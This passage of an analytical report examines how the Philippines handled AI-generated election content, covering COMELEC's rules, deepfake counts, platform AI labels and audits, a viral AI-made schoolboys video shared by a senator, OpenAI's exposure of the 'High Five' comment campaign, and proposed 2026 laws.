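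It is unclear how many show-cause orders, takedown requests, cases and penalties the AI rules produced. BABL AI's *Philippines Introduces New Guidelines on AI and Social Media Use*, a company blog post, mentions several complaints but gives no count or source, so it is not reliable evidence. Judging whether the rules deterred anyone would require a record of how many requests COMELEC sent to each platform, how many succeeded and how long they took.

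The resolution has a better reputation than this record justifies. Arizona State University's *Country Profile Philippines* calls it a landmark and one of the first frameworks in the world to deal explicitly with AI in campaigns. The profile adds that election authorities in the Maldives and Bangladesh have looked to the "Philippine model" for their own policies. The resolution gave them a detailed text to borrow from, but its influence on them doesn't show that it worked in the Philippines.

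### Eleven deepfakes, or hundreds a day

The fact-checking coalition Tsek.ph provided the lower of two very different figures for how common deepfakes were during the campaign. Gonzales and Chua reported that its partners identified 35 unique altered claims between 11 February and 10 May 2025, of which 11 (31 per cent) likely used deepfake technology.

The larger figure, 200 to 300 deepfakes detected a day, is attributed to the government's Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center (CICC). The CICC was certainly alarmed, and the headline of ABS-CBN's *Deepfakes creating 'havoc' ahead of May polls* reflects its warning. At that rate, the total over the 89 days Tsek.ph covered would have been roughly 18,000 to 27,000.

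The two figures measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Tsek.ph counted distinct claims, so a fake shared by 500 accounts would count once, while a daily count of detections could include every copy. Fact-checkers also choose what to check, usually claims that are spreading and matter to voters, and each check takes time. A monitoring system can flag material that hardly anyone has seen, or flag genuine videos by mistake. It is also unclear whether the CICC figure covers only political content, since scammers make deepfakes of public figures too, as in the Maria Ressa video.

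Neither number measures how many voters saw a deepfake or believed one. The Tsek.ph count is more useful for judging what kind of fakery mattered in the campaign, because its scope is known and people examined each claim. It suggests that about two thirds of the altered claims did not need AI, so COMELEC was right to include cheapfakes among its offences. But its definition of them covers only visual material, so a misleading cut in a genuine audio recording might fall outside it.

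### The village elections and 2028

The next test of the rules should have been the village and youth council elections of 2 November 2026, but a new law, Republic Act 12326, extended the terms of sitting officials and moved the vote to 2028, according to Damicog (2026), in *Comelec warns public against fake news on 2026 BSKE*. Challenges to the law were pending before the Supreme Court in late October. COMELEC denied a Facebook post claiming that the election would go ahead and that candidates could start filing on 26 October. A false claim about an election date is much closer to what Section 261(z)(11) was written for than most political deepfakes are, and anyone can write one without AI.

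Resolution 11064 does not carry over to 2028, and COMELEC does not appear to have issued a replacement by early December 2026. On 4 December, Radyo Pilipinas' *COMELEC, umaasa na magkaroon ng bagong batas Vs Pekeng accounts* (2026) reported that Garcia hoped a law against fake accounts and paid influencers would be in place before the 2028 election. The report, which does not mention AI, said he also wanted to regulate candidates' social media spending, which he admitted is harder to monitor because people can create so many fake accounts.

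## Whether platform labels work: AI videos and comments since the 2025 election

COMELEC required candidates and parties to disclose their use of AI, but only for the 2025 elections. After the vote, whether a political post carried an AI label depended on the uploader and on the rules of Facebook, TikTok or YouTube. The platforms have since added new ways of labelling, but they still miss a large share of AI content, and the labels that do appear seem to have little effect on what people share.

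### How a label reaches a post

A post can get an AI label in three ways. The uploader can declare that it is AI-made, the platform can read metadata that the generating program stored in the file, or the platform can run detection software on the picture and sound. The table summarises the current policies described on a Meta help page, in TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) and in YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*.

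| Platform | What uploaders must disclose | What the platform does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio made or altered digitally, but not images | Reads metadata for signs of AI; may label anything made with Meta's own AI tools |
| TikTok | Realistic AI-generated content | Reads metadata and runs detection models |
| YouTube | Realistic AI-generated or altered content | Since May 2026, labels videos in which it detects significant photorealistic use of AI |

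Disclosure is the weakest of these methods against deliberate deception, since anyone who wants a fake to pass as real has a reason not to disclose it. Meta warns that people who don't disclose may face penalties. Mansour's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* reports that the Oversight Board asked Meta to explain these penalties clearly, and that Meta replied in May 2026 that it was still assessing whether it could.

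Metadata doesn't depend on the uploader's honesty, but it is easy to lose. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that cropping an AI video, or saving it to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere, removed the metadata that many platforms look for. Platforms also remove it themselves. The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight platforms, and all eight removed this metadata, according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube added a warning, in the video's description.

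TikTok is trying to solve this with an invisible watermark that survives editing better. It adds the watermark to videos made with its own tools and to uploads that still have their C2PA data, so videos from other tools go unmarked if that data was removed before upload. Only TikTok can read the watermark, so Facebook can't use it when someone reposts a video there.

Detection software can catch files with no metadata, but it makes mistakes, so YouTube lets creators change labels they consider wrong. They can't do this for videos made with YouTube's own AI tools or videos whose C2PA data shows that they are entirely AI-generated. A dishonest uploader could presumably remove the label from any other video. Facebook has a larger gap. In a March 2026 decision, the Oversight Board reported that Meta could automatically apply its "AI info" label only to still images. A video got the label if the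 uploader disclosed the use of AI or, rarely, if someone referred the post to Meta's policy staff.

The best measure of how well platforms label AI content is a March 2026 audit by Indicator, a publication about digital deception. Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67%. YouTube labelled roughly half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram, which Meta owns, labelled 15 of 105 images. Facebook was not in the test. Every platform except Instagram had improved since an audit in October, and YouTube has since added automatic detection, so its figure may now be higher. But the test was fairly easy because it used well-known tools from companies that had promised to mark their output, and someone making a political fake can choose a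 generator that adds no mark.

### Two videos that Meta did not label

Meta has two stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", for altered media that could seriously mislead the public about something important. Only its in-house policy teams can apply them. The Board has examined two videos with Philippine connections that should have had one of these labels, and Meta's teams reviewed neither video until the Board took up its case.

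One post presented footage of a Serbian protest as a pro-Duterte rally in the Netherlands. Meta's software flagged the original post as possible misinformation, temporarily lowered it in people's feeds and queued it for fact-checkers. They didn't review it before itRolled out of the queue, which drops posts after seven days. Fact-checkers had rated similar videos false, but Meta's matching system didn't apply that rating to this copy because its soundtrack also included the song "Bayan Ko". In *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, the Oversight Board agreed that the post should stay up but said it needed a "High Risk" label. Meta had argued that others had enough time to correct the record because the midterms were two months away. The Board replied, rightly, that the arrest of a former president was a critical event in itself.

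The other video supposedly showed the Israeli city of Haifa in ruins during the war with Iran. A user in the Philippines posted it on 15 June 2025 to a page that claimed to be a news source, and it drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. Meta investigated only after the Board asked about the people behind the page. It then disabled three accounts, which also removed the page. The Board recommended a separate set of rules for AI content. Mansour wrote that Meta declined and said it was still assessing whether it could use the "High Risk" labels more often.

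### What viewers do with a label

Labeling more AI content would matter more if the labels had a clear effect. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, showed people AI-generated posts in a mock version of Facebook and found that small labels made no meaningful difference to trust or sharing. A label that covered the whole screen until the user dismissed it reduced exposure, but no platform used one. Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective* (2026) cites two 2025 studies with similar results. In one, labels did not significantly change how users engaged with posts, and in the other, a plain notice about AI had little effect on what people said they would do.

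None of this research tested Filipinos sharing political videos, and what people say in a survey can differ from what they do. Still, the results are consistent, and the platforms' own rules make a large effect less likely. YouTube says a label alone doesn't change whether it recommends a video or lets it earn money. Meta's "High Risk" label doesn't lower a post's position in the feed either, although anyone who tries to share the post sees a warning first.

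### The schoolboys video

On 14 June 2025, four days after the Senate sent Sara Duterte's impeachment case back to the House, a Facebook page called AY GRABE posted a fake 30-second street interview in which two AI-generated students opposed the impeachment. One called it politically motivated, and the other asked why anyone would single out the vice president when other offices had confidential funds too. *Dela Rosa spreads AI-flagged content backing VP Sara; draws public backlash* (Carigma, 2025) reports that the page made the clip with Veo 3, Google's video generator, and that the clip drew 7.6 million views, nearly 70,000 shares and 20,000 comments.

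Senator Ronald dela Rosa, who would help judge the case, shared the video the next day, as did Sebastian Duterte, the vice president's brother and then mayor of Davao City. Dela Rosa's caption, quoted by GMA Network, praised the children for understanding events and told "yellows" (supporters of the Aquino family's political camp) and communists to listen. He and many commenters seem to have thought the boys were real. Others quickly told him they weren't. A report republished by Tsek.ph lists the clues they found, including unreadable text on a school shirt, garbled vendors' names and distorted number plates.

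The original post disclosed its use of AI. VERA Files' *Clip of students calling VP Sara impeachment 'selective justice' is AI-GENERATED* (2025) reported that it had the hashtag #AI, a Veo watermark and a label from Meta. A fact check reposted in the AI Incident Database found no AI notice beyond the hashtag. Both could be right if Meta added the label later, as it did with another AI video that month, of a protest against Senate president Francis Escudero. VERA Files found that video had since gained an "AI info" label on Facebook's mobile app. Even if Meta labeled the original students' video, the label may not have carried over to the several Facebook reels that reused it.

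A fake video with Meta's AI label could spread more freely than an unlabelled copy that a fact-checker has rated. Under the rules the Oversight Board described in the protest case, fact-checkers may not rate a post merely for being inauthentic if it already has the label, though they can still rate a separate false claim in it. A rating of "false" or "altered" can push a post down the feed, which the label does not do.

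Dela Rosa did not apologise. "Even if it's AI…I agree with the point," he said, according to Fortune. Sara Duterte told reporters on 16 June that there was probably no problem with sharing an AI video that supported her as long as nobody turned it into a business (Chi, 2025, *Sara Duterte sees 'no problem' with using AI to generate support*). MindaNews (2025) quoted a longer version of her answer, in which she imagined making such a video herself and said it would be fine because "I'm not selling my product to people."

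Duterte's test is a poor one because a viewer who takes the boys for real is equally misled whether or not the page earns anything. Dela Rosa's defence is better, because an argument about selective justice doesn't become wrong when an invented schoolboy makes it. The palace press officer, Claire Castro, went too far when she suggested that nobody could call an issue legitimate if it came from AI or fake news. But dela Rosa's caption also presented the invented boys as evidence that even children could see what was going on.

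The same objection applies to the people who make these videos. Bernard Senocip, who made one in which an elderly fish vendor supports the impeachment, told AFP that such characters let people express opinions while avoiding criticism. The maker of the schoolboys video said real students had supplied the views. Both videos faked an interview, though they didn't impersonate anybody. People pay attention to street interviews because the speakers seem to be ordinary people talking without a script. A cartoon could have made the same points without relying on that credibility.

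A clear label would deal with this problem for viewers who care whether the boys exist, but it does nothing about a senator who keeps defending the post after learning that they don't. South China Morning Post's *In the Philippines, AI fakes duel over VP Sara Duterte's impeachment* noted that many of Duterte's supporters agreed with him and said the video still made a valid point. Regine Cabato, a journalist who covers influence operations, said it was up to officials to avoid becoming "superspreaders" of fake content. The practice has continued, and PressOne.PH has since investigated a network of Facebook pages that used AI-generated content to promote the Dutertes.

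### Operation High Five

Two weeks before the schoolboys appeared, OpenAI described a campaign for the other side in *Operation "High Five"* (2025). OpenAI said it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts connected to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. The name refers to the five TikTok channels involved and the cheerful, emoji-filled comments.

The operators used ChatGPT in three stages:

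1. They gave it social media posts about Philippine politics, especially about President Marcos, and asked what themes the replies should take up.
2. They had it write large batches of comments on each theme in English and Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. Most comments were no longer than ten words.
3. They used it to write sales pitches and statistics about the campaign, probably for their current client and for future ones.

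The TikTok channels began posting in mid-February 2025, just after the House impeached Vice President Sara Duterte and the national campaign opened. They all posted the same videos with different captions, and dozens of other accounts commented on them. On Facebook, the comments appeared under mainstream outlets' news reports. The comments usually praised Marcos or attacked Duterte, whom some called "Princess Fiona", possibly after the character in *Shrek*.

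The operation posted thousands of comments, but none that OpenAI found had ten or more likes, replies or shares, and most had none. OpenAI put the operation in the second-lowest category of a scale for influence operations, meaning that it was active on several platforms with little sign that real people had picked up its content. This is good evidence that the comments didn't spread, but weaker evidence that they had no influence. The stated aim on Facebook was to flood the comment sections, and somebody can scroll past 50 comments praising the president and get an impression of public opinion without clicking on any of them.

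OpenAI did not name the client, and nothing in its report shows that Marcos or his office ordered the work. It also did not publish the evidence connecting the accounts to Comm&Sense or include a reply from the firm. Some of the ChatGPT output was ordinary marketing copy, which OpenAI considered consistent with a PR firm serving several clients.

AI labels are of almost no use against a campaign like this. The disclosure rules at Facebook, TikTok and YouTube cover realistic images, video and audio. Text pasted from a chatbot into a comment box has no metadata, and a ten-word comment is too short for software to tell reliably whether a person wrote it. The main deception was that dozens of accounts posed as independent citizens. Even a perfect AI label would not reveal that, and the comments would have misled readers just as much if paid staff had typed them all by hand.

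Rules against fake accounts are a better fit, and platforms do enforce them. TikTok reported removing 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, according to Tubefilter. In this case, though, the AI company, OpenAI, exposed the operation because it could read the operators' requests. OpenAI believes the operators tried several times to return after the ban. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company would have seen their requests.

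### The 2026 proposals for new laws

The law the National Bureau of Investigation requested in May 2026 would cover both fake accounts and deceptive AI content, which raise different free-speech questions. Investigators can show that one firm runs 50 accounts under invented names without deciding whether the comments are true. To enforce a law against deceptive AI content, officials would have to judge the content itself. Dela Rosa posted the schoolboys video from his own verified account, so a ban on fake accounts would not have affected him. A ban on deceptive AI content might have applied to him, but it would have punished him for a post about an ongoing political dispute. It could equally have applied to Senocip, a private citizen on the opposite side.

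The Oversight Board's protest decision sets out the usual human rights standard, under which falsehood alone does not justify removing speech. A restriction must be clear, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. Critics of new penalties also have reason to worry about who would enforce them. The Board noted that threats to journalists had continued under Marcos, and the prosecutions of Rappler under Duterte show what a hostile government can do with existing laws. Because the bureau is part of the president's administration, it might pursue the makers of the schoolboys video more vigorously than a firm that floods Facebook with praise for the president.

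Supporters of a new law can answer that the current law also harms free speech, because police dealing with a fake have to rely on a vague offence from 1930. A statute limited to coordinated networks and requiring proof of intent to deceive would protect ordinary users better. Supporters can also point to a study, cited by the Board, in which a record 67% of people were more worried about disinformation by mid-2025. These are reasonable arguments for a narrow law on fake accounts and hidden paid campaigns, but much less convincing ones for a general offence of posting deceptive AI content.

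Congress could instead regulate the platforms. Indicator lists India, South Korea and Vietnam among the places where rules on AI labels have been approved or are about to take effect. A law requiring platforms to preserve metadata and display labels would apply regardless of a video's message, which makes it easier to defend on free-speech grounds. It would also address the failures that Indicator measured, but it would have made little difference to dela Rosa and none to the comments in Operation High Five.

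Congress does not appear to have passed any of the penalties lawmakers proposed in June, and in early December COMELEC's chairman was still hoping for a new law.
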